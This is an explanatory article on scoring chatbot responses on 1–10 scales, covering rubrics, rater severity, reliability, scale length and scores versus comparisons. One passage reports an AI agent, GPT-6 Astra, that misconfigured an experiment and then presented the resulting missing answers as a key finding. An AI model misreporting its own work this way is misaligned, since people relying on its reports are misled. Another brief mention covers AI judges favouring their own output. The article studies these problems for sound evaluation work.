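# Human rating of chatbot responses on a 1–10 scale: scoring criteria, rater calibration and agreement between raters

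## What it means to score a chatbot response from 1 to 10

To measure how well a chatbot answers, people read responses one at a time and give each a number, often from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), without knowing which model wrote it. Researchers then average the numbers, mostly to compare models or to find out whether an automatic grader agrees with people. Much of the theory comes from psychology and educational testing, where examiners have long had to ask how much a mark depends on the person who gave it. A chatbot's score likewise depends on the rater and the criteria as well as the response.

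### One rating from start to finish

A parent might ask a chatbot to explain to a seven-year-old why the sky is blue. The organisers of a study give this request to several models and store the responses under code numbers. A rater, the person who does the scoring, sees the request and one response, which together are called an item. The rater isn't shown where the response came from, because someone who sees a famous model's name may score its reputation instead.

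The rater sees the item next to a rubric, the written criteria for each score. Under a rubric for explanations, a response might earn a 9 or 10 if it is correct, complete and in words a seven-year-old knows. A correct response full of terms like "wavelength" might get a 5 or 6, and a response with the wrong cause a 1 or 2. Each of these descriptions is an anchor, which fixes the meaning of one score or band of scores. A rater who finds the physics correct but one long word too hard for a seven-year-old might enter a 7.

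Other raters score the same item separately. When everyone has finished, the organisers match code numbers to models and average the scores, usually by type of request, such as mathematics, creative writing or medical advice. Suppose model X averages 7.4 in mathematics and 6.1 in creative writing, and model Y averages 6.9 and 6.8. With equally many items of each type, the overall averages are nearly equal, at 6.75 and 6.85, even though X is the better choice for mathematics and Y for creative writing.

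Scoring a chatbot response from 1 to 10 is a form of pointwise rating, in which the rater scores one response on its own. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses to the same request and chooses the better one. The main argument for comparison is that the rater doesn't have to apply a scale consistently throughout the day. However, the better response may still be bad.

Both formats also appear in the instructions for automatic judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. An early and much-copied example is MT-Bench, a test built on two-turn conversations. One of the prompts printed in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) instructs the judge to compare the response with a reference answer, correct any mistakes, give an explanation and then rate the response "on a scale of 1 to 10". The prompt of a later test, Arena-Hard-Auto, which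 appears in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), uses the other format. The judge first writes its own answer to the request and then decides "which assistant's answer is better".

Prompts that ask a model to rate responses commonly use a ten-point scale, while studies with human raters often use five, seven or 100 points. Doubling a score from a 1–5 scale does not convert it accurately to a 1–10 scale. For example, 3 is the midpoint of the first scale, but doubling it gives 6, and the midpoint of the second is 5.5. An average score means little unless the reader knows the scale and whether people or models did the rating.

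### The four parts of a score

Suppose three raters give the blue-sky response 8, 7 and 5. The average is 6.67. What should one make of the gap between the 8 and the 5? A simple model splits every score into four parts:

score = overall mean + quality of the item + severity of the rater + leftover error

In symbols, for item *i* and rater *r*:

$$X_{ir} = \mu + q_i + s_r + e_{ir}$$

The overall mean, μ, is the average of all scores in the study. The quality term, *q*, is how far this response is above or below that mean. Severity, *s*, is how far a rater tends to score above or below other raters, whatever the response. It is negative for severe raters and positive for lenient ones. The last term, *e*, covers everything else, including misreadings, fatigue and tastes particular to this rater.

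We cannot tell from the three scores which part is responsible for the gap, because there are eight unknowns (one mean, one quality, three severities and three errors). More scores from the same raters help. The table shows two possible outcomes when raters A, B and C score three more responses. The first row is the same in both.

| | A (C is harsh) | B (C is harsh) | C (C is harsh) | A (C differs) | B (C differs) | C (C differs) |
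|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Response 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Response 3 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Response 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Rater's average | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

In the left half, C scores every response three points below A. The overall mean is 6.17, response 1 has a quality of +0.5, and C has a severity of −1.67. These add up to the 5 that C gave, with no error left over. The raters never give a response the same score, but they agree perfectly about which responses are better. Subtracting each rater's severity changes all three scores for response 1 to 6.67.

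In the right half, the same 5 has a different cause. All three raters average 6.5, so none is harsher or more lenient than the others, and there is no severity to subtract. C's 5 is 1.67 points below the average for response 1, and the whole difference goes into the leftover term. Calling that term "error" is misleading, because C may have a good reason for the low score. C may teach seven-year-olds, for example, and be the only one of the three who knows which words they understand. Dropping C as an outlier would then discard the best-informed score in the set.

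Even with the larger table, the leftover term combines real opinions with careless slips. To tell them apart, the organisers would need C to score the same responses again some weeks later, without seeing the earlier scores. A rater who gives much the same scores again probably holds a real opinion. The model can only estimate how severe raters are relative to each other. If A, B and C were all one point too generous, their scores would look exactly like those of a fair panel rating slightly better responses. The model also assumes that a rater is equally severe on every item, so if someone is strict about poetry and lenient about arithmetic, that difference ends up in the leftover term too.

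How much rater severity matters depends on which models each rater scores. Suppose that, of the raters in the left half, A scores only model X's responses and C scores only model Y's. If the two models are equally good, X's average is still three points higher. If A and C each score both models, their severity affects both averages equally, and the difference between the averages is correct.

### Reliability and validity

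Reliability is the degree to which scores are free of measurement error. In psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, reliability is the variance that comes from true differences between items divided by the total variance of the scores. Variance is the usual measure of spread, and if the parts of a score are independent, their variances add up.

In an invented example, quality has a variance of 1.5, rater severity 1.0 and leftover error 1.5, for a total of 4.0. If a different rater, picked at random, scores each item, the reliability of a single score is 1.5 / 4.0 = 0.375, and well over half of the variance does not come from differences in quality. If one rater scores all the items, severity shifts every score equally and doesn't affect comparisons between items, so reliability rises to 1.5 / 3.0 = 0.5. Paying three people to score every item and averaging their scores raises reliability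 to 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75, because averaging cuts the error variance to a third.

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which scores reflect differences between responses rather than differences between raters or chance. Nobody can observe a response's true quality directly, so researchers estimate reliability from how well raters agree, using statistics such as the intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha.

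Reliability describes a particular set of scores, so the same raters can be more reliable in one study than in another. If three raters score responses from a handful of leading models, nearly all of them good, the variance of quality might fall from 1.5 to 0.3. With the error variance of their averaged scores unchanged at 0.5, the reliability of those averages drops from 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75 to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The raters are no worse at the job, but their error is now larger relative to the differences between responses. This makes it harder to compare the best models, since raters look least reliable where the differences are smallest.

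Scores are valid if they measure the quality they are meant to measure, which is a separate matter from reliability. If a chatbot tells the seven-year-old, in charming prose, that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, three raters who know no physics might all give it a 9. They would agree perfectly, but their scores would be worthless as a measure of correctness. High reliability therefore does not establish validity, but low reliability does limit it, because scores that consist mostly of error cannot track correctness or anything else very closely.

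### Who uses the scores, and why people still grade by hand

Chatbot companies, academic researchers and independent testing groups collect human scores for different purposes. Comparing models requires only average scores, and much of the error in individual scores averages out over many items. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, also combines many human judgements to compare agents, though not on a ten-point scale. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each piece of work with a paid professional's, and the main result is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test was released. In a later round, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

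Checking an automatic judge depends more on the accuracy of individual scores, because the researcher compares the judge's score for each response with the human one. The human scores are treated as correct, so even a flawless judge will seem to disagree with the raters if their scores contain a lot of random error.

Developers can also use the scores to train a reward model, which predicts the score a person would give, and then train the chatbot to produce responses with high predicted scores. Validity matters most in this use, because if raters favour charming prose over correct physics, the training pushes the chatbot to do the same.

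Automatic judges are much cheaper than people and now do much of the grading. One reason for caution is self-preference, the bias of models towards their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

The research group Epoch AI graded the results by hand when it tested whether models could do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, and made one attempt without human help.

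In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report scores as the percentage of rubric items met, where the rubric held the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. The paper warns against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met mostly the easier items, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Similarly, an average of 6.5 out of 10 may describe a usable response or one that somebody has to redo, depending on how the rubric defines that score.

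A grader has to catch errors like one GPT-6 Astra made in a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. A grader who checked only for a clear write-up with a striking result might well have given it high marks. To notice the error, the grader would have to ask why the answers were missing.

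*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in its November round met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

According to Hong and colleagues, part of the explanation is that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Graphic design is hard to grade. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a graph too crowded to communicate well, while an Epoch designer with the same task made a clean, simple chart. A person sees the difference at a glance, but it would be hard to write a rule that a program could use to check for it.

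## Choosing the scale: ten points, fewer points or comparisons

A 1–10 scale is a reasonable choice for scoring chatbot responses, though little evidence favours it over a seven-point scale. Survey researchers have studied the length of rating scales for a century, and most have found clear gains up to five or seven points and small gains beyond that. It is harder to say whether people should score responses or compare them.

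### How many points people can use

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, most of them students, to rate the service in a shop or restaurant they had visited. Everyone rated the same five features, such as promptness, on ten scales of two to eleven points and on a scale from 0 to 100. Only the two ends of each scale had labels. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

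The table gives the results for some of the scales. Retest reliability is the correlation between answers to the first and second questionnaires. Discriminating power is a t statistic, which is higher when the scale more clearly separates respondents who were happy with the service overall from those who were unhappy. The last two columns show the respondents' own marks for each scale, out of 100.

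| Points | Retest reliability | Discriminating power | Ease of use | Room to express feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 16.8 | 81.4 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 20.8 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 20.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 23.7 | 81.0 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 22.3 | 83.2 | 76.0 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 23.0 | 76.7 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 23.4 | 74.1 | 79.3 |

Scales of two to four points did worst on nearly every measure. Scales with five or more points differed much less from one another. Retest reliability did not differ significantly between five and ten points, and only the three-point scale had significantly lower discriminating power than any other. Respondents liked ten points best overall because they found it almost as easy to use as five and much better for expressing what they felt.

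Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) reached a similar result with simulated answers in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*. They varied the number of options from two to nine and found that four to seven worked best, with hardly any gain beyond seven.

*Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (Sun, Schmidt and Henry, 2025) reports simulations under two assumptions about rater error. If people are equally precise on every scale, reliability rises with the number of points and levels off somewhere between five and ten. If extra points make people less precise, the best number of points is seven, five or four, depending on how fast the error grows. The second assumption is plausible for chatbot responses, because a rater who can always tell a good explanation from a fair one may still waver between a 7 and an 8. But extra points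 do not always have this effect. In an experiment the paper cites, people recorded their moods several times a day for two weeks, and answers on a 0–100 slider correlated better with separate measures of mental health than answers on a seven-point scale.

The length of the scale also affects the average. *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?* (Dawes, 2008) describes a telephone survey in which three groups of the public answered the same eight questions on a five-, seven- or ten-point scale. After rescaling, the five- and seven-point averages matched, but the ten-point average was 0.3 points lower. The spread and shape of the answers hardly differed.

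Anyone who wants to set a 1–5 score beside a 1–10 score can keep the ends of the two scales in line with

$$\text{new score} = 1 + \frac{9}{4}(\text{old score} - 1)$$

which turns a 3 into 5.5 and a 4 into 7.75. Dawes's result suggests that a small gap may remain even so. A model that averages 7.5 on a ten-point scale may be no worse than one that averages the equivalent of 7.8 on a five-point scale.

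One objection to long scales is that people leave most of the points unused. According to *Do people use all response options*, by the research firm MeasuringU, Dawes's respondents used on average 2.9 points of a five-point scale and 4.0 of a ten-point scale. The firm argues that the eight questions were very similar, so respondents had little reason to vary their answers. Raters can also neglect the middle of a short scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a paper on training a model to ask good research questions, more than 85% of the ratings on a 1–5 scale were a 1 or a 5.

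For chatbots, the bigger worry is probably that scores cluster at the top of the scale. MeasuringU reanalysed ratings of insurance websites and found that 59% of answers were the top score on a five-point scale, against 34% on a seven-point scale and 30% on an eleven-point scale. Chatbot raters can be just as generous. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people scored a small model's responses from 1 to 7. About 80% of the scores were above the midpoint, and many were a 7. If a weak model often gets the top score, a short scale leaves little room to show that a strong one is better.

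### One person's consistency and agreement between people

Most of this research measures whether a person gives the same answer twice. In a chatbot study, different people need to give the same response similar scores, and a scale that produces consistent answers from one person may not produce agreement between people.

In Preston and Colman's study, each respondent rated a shop or restaurant of their own choosing, so there was no way to measure agreement between raters. A lenient respondent gives high marks both times, and that leniency counts as a real, stable difference in the retest correlation. In a chatbot study, the same leniency is an error because it pushes two raters' scores for the same response apart. In the earlier example of a harsh rater, A and C could each give exactly the same scores two weeks later and still be three points apart on every response.

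A longer scale also gives people more ways to score the same opinion. Two raters who both consider a response good will agree if the only options are bad, fair and good, but on a ten-point scale one may give it a 7 and the other a 9.

Preston and Colman's review of earlier work includes some studies of agreement between raters. In 1924 Symonds recommended seven points for this purpose. In the 1950s Bendig found that agreement was about the same on scales of three to nine points and lower at eleven. A 1985 simulation by Cicchetti and colleagues found that agreement improved up to seven points and then barely changed, even with 100. The pattern is roughly the same as for consistency, but none of these studies had raters read a page of text and judge several qualities at once.

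### The same items on three scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agreement on three scales in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with about a week or more between scales and a new item order each time. The items came in equal numbers from six existing tests. Only the 25 from MT-Bench were ordinary chatbot conversations; the others included news summaries, answers to moral dilemmas and pairs of sentences to rate for similarity. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also scored the items.

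The table shows intraclass correlations (ICCs), where 1 means all the variation in scores comes from differences between items. The panel figures are for the average of all 12 people's scores, and the judge figures compare that average with the six models' average score.

| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items: panel of 12 people | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| All 150 items: one person (implied) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
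| All 150 items: people and judges | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| MT-Bench only: panel of 12 people | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.862 |
| MT-Bench only: one person (implied) | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| MT-Bench only: people and judges | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues report human figures only for the panel, but the single-rater figures can be calculated from them. Averaging 12 people's scores divides the error variance by 12. A panel ICC of 0.941 means that real differences account for 0.941 of the variance in the panel's scores and error for 0.059. One person's error variance is 12 times as large, or 0.708, so the single-rater ICC is 0.941 / (0.941 + 0.708) = 0.57. Most studies cannot pay 12 people to read every response, so the single-rater rows are a better guide to what they should expect.

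Li and colleagues recommend 0–5, where people and judges agreed best overall. The case against 0–10 is weaker than that result suggests. The panel figures differ by at most 0.016, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so chance could explain the gap. Nearly all of the drop on 0–10 comes from the six men, whose ICC was 0.836, compared with about 0.90 on the other two scales. The six women's ICC was 0.932, almost the same as on 0–5. In a group of six, one or two people using the scale oddly could cause this drop.

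The gap between people and judges also changed little with the scale. On average the two differed by 11.1% of the range on 0–5 and by 12.2% on 0–10, a difference of about a tenth of a point out of ten. On MT-Bench, the part of the study closest to ordinary chatbot rating, people and judges agreed best on 0–10, but it had only 25 items, too few to prove that ten points are better.

The study tests the range of numbers printed on the form, not how many choices a rater has, which is another reason not to read it as a comparison of five points with ten. The students could enter fractions on every scale, and the MT-Bench instructions allowed one decimal place. A 0–5 scale with one decimal place has 51 possible scores, while a 1–10 scale in whole numbers has 10.

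Putting people and automatic judges on the same scale removes an avoidable source of disagreement. When the scale changed, the judges' own MT-Bench scores agreed only moderately with each other, even after conversion to a common scale (average ICC 0.74). AlignBench, a Chinese-language chatbot test, introduced this problem by having people score from 1 to 5 and its automatic judge from 1 to 10.

### Proportions and rankings

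Raters can also express quality as a proportion or rank several responses. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, compared four formats on 50 Reddit conversations, each with responses from three chatbots. For each format, a separate group of 40 crowdworkers judged how readable and coherent the responses were.

One group used a 1–6 scale. Two groups used magnitude estimation, in which the rater sees a response with a known value and scores the others in proportion to it, here from 0 to 999. The human-written response always had a value of 100 for one of these groups, while a program calculated its value for the other. The last group used best-worst scaling, which in this study meant ranking the responses from best to worst.

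| Format | Readability ICC: consistency / agreement | Coherence ICC: consistency / agreement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 scale | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 33 min |
| Magnitude estimation, reference worth 100 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 42.8 min |
| Magnitude estimation, calculated reference | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 43 min |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 32.5 min |

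The consistency ICC ignores differences in rater severity, while the agreement ICC counts them as error. On the 1–6 scale, the ICC for readability drops from 0.75 for consistency to 0.59 for agreement, so some raters must have been much harsher than others. Ranking removes this problem because every rater assigns the same set of ranks. But ranking did no better than the 1–6 scale when differences in severity were ignored.

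The apparent clear advantage of magnitude estimation with a fixed reference may be partly due to anchoring. In the same study, readability and coherence scores correlated at nearly 0.8 when a reference value was on the screen, compared with 0.1 on the 1–6 scale. Raters may have stayed close to the reference number for both qualities, which would raise agreement without making the scores more accurate. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect this effect themselves. They did not test a long scale without a reference, so the benefit may come from the example and not from the extra numbers.

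### Scores or comparisons

With comparisons, raters don't have to apply a scale consistently. Researchers who study whole conversations have also long complained about scores. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) notes that scores often fail to show a statistically significant difference between two chatbots.

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, examined 3,608 conversations that Amazon Alexa customers had rated from 1 to 5. The customers gave 44% of them a 5, but an expert who reviewed 50 of these gave 27 a lower score. Experts also compared about 400 pairs of conversations, and their choices contradicted the customers' ratings in roughly a third. The rate was 45% for pairs rated one point apart and 16% for pairs rated four points apart. Because customers gave the scores and experts made the comparisons, the disagreement could reflect the customers' lack of training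 as much as the use of scores.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested both methods with the same people, though on Chinese paintings rather than text. Fifteen experts, five for each type of painting, scored 150 works from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with scores. Each expert gave a painting one score per criterion but compared it with about 24 others, so the comparisons provided more data. Zhao and colleagues report that agreement was still higher with comparisons when they used equal numbers of judgements.

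In the best evidence on chatbot responses, experts agreed no more when they ranked responses than when they scored them. For each of 413 tasks in *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), two business experts judged responses from the same six models. Each expert scored every response from 1 to 5 on five qualities and also ranked all six. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, was 0.34 between the two experts' rankings and 0.35 between the orders implied by their scores. Without ties, a tau of 0.34 means that two experts put about 67% of pairs in the same order. An expert's own ranking and scores matched much better, with a tau of 0.77, so the low agreement between experts reflects different opinions of the responses.

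Comparisons are also only moderately stable over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Even when they first called one response "much better", they chose it again only 74% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues collected both scores from 1 to 7 and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses, counting equal scores as a tie. The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

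Most of these mismatches involve ties. In 45% of all pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The two formats gave opposite winners in 14% of pairs, and when both gave a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time. A scale with more points should produce fewer ties, which is a modest argument for ten points rather than seven. Some of the remaining mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. One person's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie.

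The choice of format can still change which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of a chatbot, one using scores and the other using comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5. They measured how often each version beat a reference model. When people compared responses, the comparison-based version gained 11.2 percentage points over the original chatbot and the score-based version gained 5.3. When people gave scores, the comparison-based version gained 4.3 points and the score-based version gained 5. The score-based version's 0.7-point lead is tiny, but the comparison-based version had led by 5.9 points when people compared responses.

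Direct scores and comparisons agree more closely when many judgements are combined. Agreement on a single pair of responses is much harder to reach than agreement on an overall ranking. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports that, on one set of texts, experts' direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with scores derived from many people's comparisons.

Comparisons cannot show whether any of the responses is good enough. In *EuroExec*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on about half of the tasks but failed 43% of all tasks. The passing standard was fairly lenient, requiring an average score of at least 3 out of 5 and at least 60% of a checklist. Rankings alone would have hidden these failures and the size of the lead on each task, since a narrow win and a wide one both count as first place.

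With many models, scoring takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. For each request, *n* models need *n* scores but have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible comparisons. Six models need six scores or 15 comparisons, and 20 models need 20 scores or 190 comparisons. Raters don't have to compare every pair, though. Zhao and colleagues used half the pairs, and in a separate check, a ranking from half the pairs correlated 0.986 with the ranking from all of them. Comparing each model only with a fixed baseline takes even fewer comparisons, but the results then depend on the baseline.

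### Which format to use

Comparisons make more sense than scores when the only question is which of two similar models is better. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) also recommends comparisons for subtle differences, and separate ratings where a direct comparison matters less. Scores make more sense when researchers need averages by category, expect to add models later or want to know whether responses are usable. Raters can also do both, scoring everything first and then comparing only the models whose averages are nearly equal.

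A five-point scale suits raters who are short of time and responses that vary widely in quality. A seven-point scale has the most support from survey research. A ten-point scale lets raters make finer distinctions between good responses, which matters when most responses are good, and many automatic judges already use it. A 0–100 scale is slower and harder to use, and on MT-Bench it gave the lowest agreement between human raters.

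Labelled bands are a compromise between five points and ten. A rubric might describe 1–2 as unusable, 3–4 as poor, 5–6 as usable after changes, 7–8 as good and 9–10 as excellent. The rater picks a band, then chooses its lower or upper number. Li and colleagues used similar bands for MT-Bench, with five labels from "Poor" to "Excellent" on the 0–5 scale, though they did not test the same scale without labels. If raters cannot tell a 7 from an 8, the organisers can merge the two numbers in each band afterwards and still have a labelled five-point scale.

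Bands are also a reason to start the scale at 1 rather than 0, because ten whole numbers divide evenly into five bands of two. A scale from 0 to 10 has eleven, so one band has to be wider than the rest. Courser and Lavrakas (2012) point out in *Item-Nonresponse and the 10-Point Response Scale in Telephone Surveys* that researchers call both versions a "10-point scale".

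## Writing scoring criteria for each category of request

Raters need to know what a response must contain to fall in the band labelled "good", and this depends on the request. For example, correctness is essential in a proof, but a short story without errors can still be dull. The organisers sort the requests into categories, choose criteria for each, describe what a response needs for each band of scores, and try the rubric on a few responses before the rating session.

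### Sorting requests and choosing criteria

*AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) sorts 683 Chinese-language requests into eight categories and gives GPT-4 detailed rules for scoring responses from 1 to 10. Human raters instead used the 1–5 scale mentioned earlier to score 3,200 responses (eight models' answers to 400 of the requests). The paper attributes this choice to the limits of human cognition. AlignBench is therefore a useful example of how to write a ten-point rubric, but it doesn't show whether people can apply one.

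In every category, GPT-4 had to judge whether the response was factually correct and met the user's needs. The other criteria depended on the type of question.

| Type of question | Categories | Further criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Factual or explanatory | Basic language tasks, Chinese language and culture, professional knowledge | Clarity, completeness |
| Reasoning | Mathematics, logical reasoning | Logical coherence, completeness |
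| Generative | Writing, role play | Logical coherence, creativity, richness |
| Recommendation | Open-ended questions | Fairness and responsibility, creativity |

Categories can share criteria when the same qualities make a response good in each. For example, Liu and colleagues list translation under basic language tasks but score it by the generative criteria because it takes some creativity. Topic is a poor guide to which requests should share criteria. Explaining a sonnet belongs with answering factual questions, while writing one belongs with writing stories. Some requests fit two categories, such as a request for a poem to teach children the planets. Organisers should decide how to categorise these before they see any responses, or they may pick the category that suits a favourite model.

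*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed criteria for POLLUX, a Russian-language test with 35 types of task. Of its 66 criteria, 13 apply to any text, 13 depend on the style or field (correct terminology, for example) and 40 belong to particular tasks, such as the metre of a poem. To choose the general criteria, five of the researchers compared 22 candidates two at a time and merged any pair that at least three of them thought overlapped. Without such a check, a rubric could score "clear" and "easy to follow" separately and give clarity double weight in the average.

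Specialists scored the criteria that needed their knowledge, and a general panel of crowd raters helped with the rest.

| Criteria | Who scored them | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Critical violations | Crowd panel and one expert panel | 5 |
| General | Editors and crowd panel | 3 |
| Subjective impression | Crowd panel and one expert panel | 3 |
| Style or field | Expert panel for that style | 2 |
| Task | Expert panel for that task | 2 |

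Raters marked critical violations as present or absent. They scored every other criterion 0 (inadequate), 1 (acceptable) or 2 (excellent) and wrote a reason for each score. A three-point scale can be enough in this design because a response had about 16 criteria on average, and the mean of 16 scores can take many values.

The drawback is the time and money required. Scoring one response on all its criteria took 50 minutes on average, and the whole project took 24,447 hours and cost about $262,000. Martynov and colleagues used only two raters for the specialist criteria because they could not find more experts. The two raters disagreed in 15,300 cases, and there was no third score to resolve the disagreement.

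### Deciding what a good response needs

A rubric should include requirements that a request implies but does not state. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes. For each request in the project, two experts separately wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing any responses, so they could not tailor the criteria to one they liked. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping the criteria that both experts supported and removing vague or overlapping ones. Most requests ended up with four to six criteria.

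Models can write criteria too, but these often overlook what matters most in the request. One user typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate. The experts' criteria favored a response that asked for the rate. A model's criteria rewarded correct arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% scored higher. Across five methods of generating criteria, models produced only 26% to 54% of the criteria that the experts had written.

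Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the criteria affect human raters' accuracy. Two people with experience of evaluating text chose the better response in each of 100 pairs. They were right 92% of the time with the experts' criteria and 61% with criteria written by Gemini, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The gap is too wide to be explained by which 100 pairs were chosen, but two people are too few to represent raters in general.

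Zhang and colleagues also chose unusually hard pairs. In many of them, the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, so raters needed a good rubric more than usual. The raters also compared responses rather than scoring each one. Poor criteria would probably damage scores from 1 to 10 too, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

### Score bands and example responses

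Once the criteria are settled, the organisers describe what a response must be like to earn each score. Ten separate descriptions would be hard to write and harder to remember, so Liu and colleagues used five bands:

| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| 9–10 | Far better than the reference answer and nearly perfect on every criterion |
| 7–8 | About as good as the reference answer, and good on every criterion |
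| 5–6 | Broadly meets the user's needs but is weak on some criteria |
| 3–4 | Harmless and free of serious errors, but poor and not what the user needed |
| 1–2 | Irrelevant, harmful or wrong in something essential |

GPT-4 drafted the reference answers, and people corrected them, with web sources to back up factual claims. Each reference answer is an anchor with a fixed score of 8, which leaves room for better responses and discourages the judge from giving a 10 to any competent response. This seems to have worked, since GPT-4 gave far fewer 9s and 10s with the bands than with a general prompt adapted from MT-Bench, and its scores were distributed more like the human scores.

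The bands helped less with agreement between GPT-4 and human raters. For responses to the same request, the average correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human scores was 0.618 with the general prompt, 0.628 with the bands, and 0.638 with the bands and separate criteria for each type of question. Liu and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on which of two responses scored higher. They agreed 75.1% of the time with the general prompt, 72.4% with the bands alone, and 75.3% with the bands and separate criteria. These differences are small and concern a model's use of the rubric.

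A reference answer can also mislead. One request was for the year the modern Olympics began, and the reference was just "1896". A response with the right year also claimed that more than 30 countries took part, when the true number was 13. GPT-4 praised the extra background and gave the response a 9. Another reference wrongly named Japan as the country with the highest GDP among those that border China, and GPT-4 marked down a response that correctly named India. Human raters could easily make either mistake if they check a response only against the reference.

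Raters who see only an example scored 8 have to guess what a 4 looks like. It is better to provide a real response for each band, with a sentence explaining its score, and to keep these examples out of the rating session. Creative categories need at least two examples at the same level in different styles, or raters may mark stories down for not resembling the example.

### Errors that cap the score

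Some errors should limit the score however good the rest of the response is. Liu and colleagues' lowest band works as a cap, because a response with an essential factual error must get a 1 or 2. One request in AlignBench was to calculate

$$\int_0^1 x^n\,dx$$

for a positive whole number *n*. The answer is 1/(*n* + 1). The response worked through several cases at length, made a mistake in the case *n* = 1 and arrived at a general formula that gives 1/*n*. With the general prompt, GPT-4 called this a minor error, praised the reasoning and gave a 7. With the full rubric, it gave 2 for correctness, 2 for meeting the user's needs, 6 for coherence and 2 for completeness, and an overall score of 3.

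The second result is much more sensible, but it still breaks the rule. A wrong final formula is surely an essential error, so the overall score should have been no more than 2. The 3 equals the average of the four criterion scores, and a tired human rater could make the same mistake. It is safer to have raters tick a box when they find an error that caps the score, and let a program apply the cap.

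The main drawback of caps is that they magnify disagreement between raters. If one rater considers an error essential and another considers it trivial, they may give scores of 2 and 8, when without a cap they might have given 5 and 7. It helps to define an essential error, for example as "an error that would give a user who relied on the response the wrong answer to the question asked". A milder cap, of perhaps 6, for errors of detail also helps.

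For POLLUX, Martynov and colleagues removed any sample that even one rater had flagged for a critical violation, rather than capping its scores. This keeps broken output from distorting the averages for style or creativity, but it also excludes a model's worst failures from its average, whereas a cap would keep them in.

### Combining the criteria

With caps, the overall score is

$$\text{overall} = \min\left(c,\ \sum_k w_k x_k\right)$$

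where *x* is the score on each criterion, the weights *w* add up to 1, and *c* is the lowest cap that applies, or 10 if none does. In the integral example, equal weights give 3 and the cap lowers it to 2.

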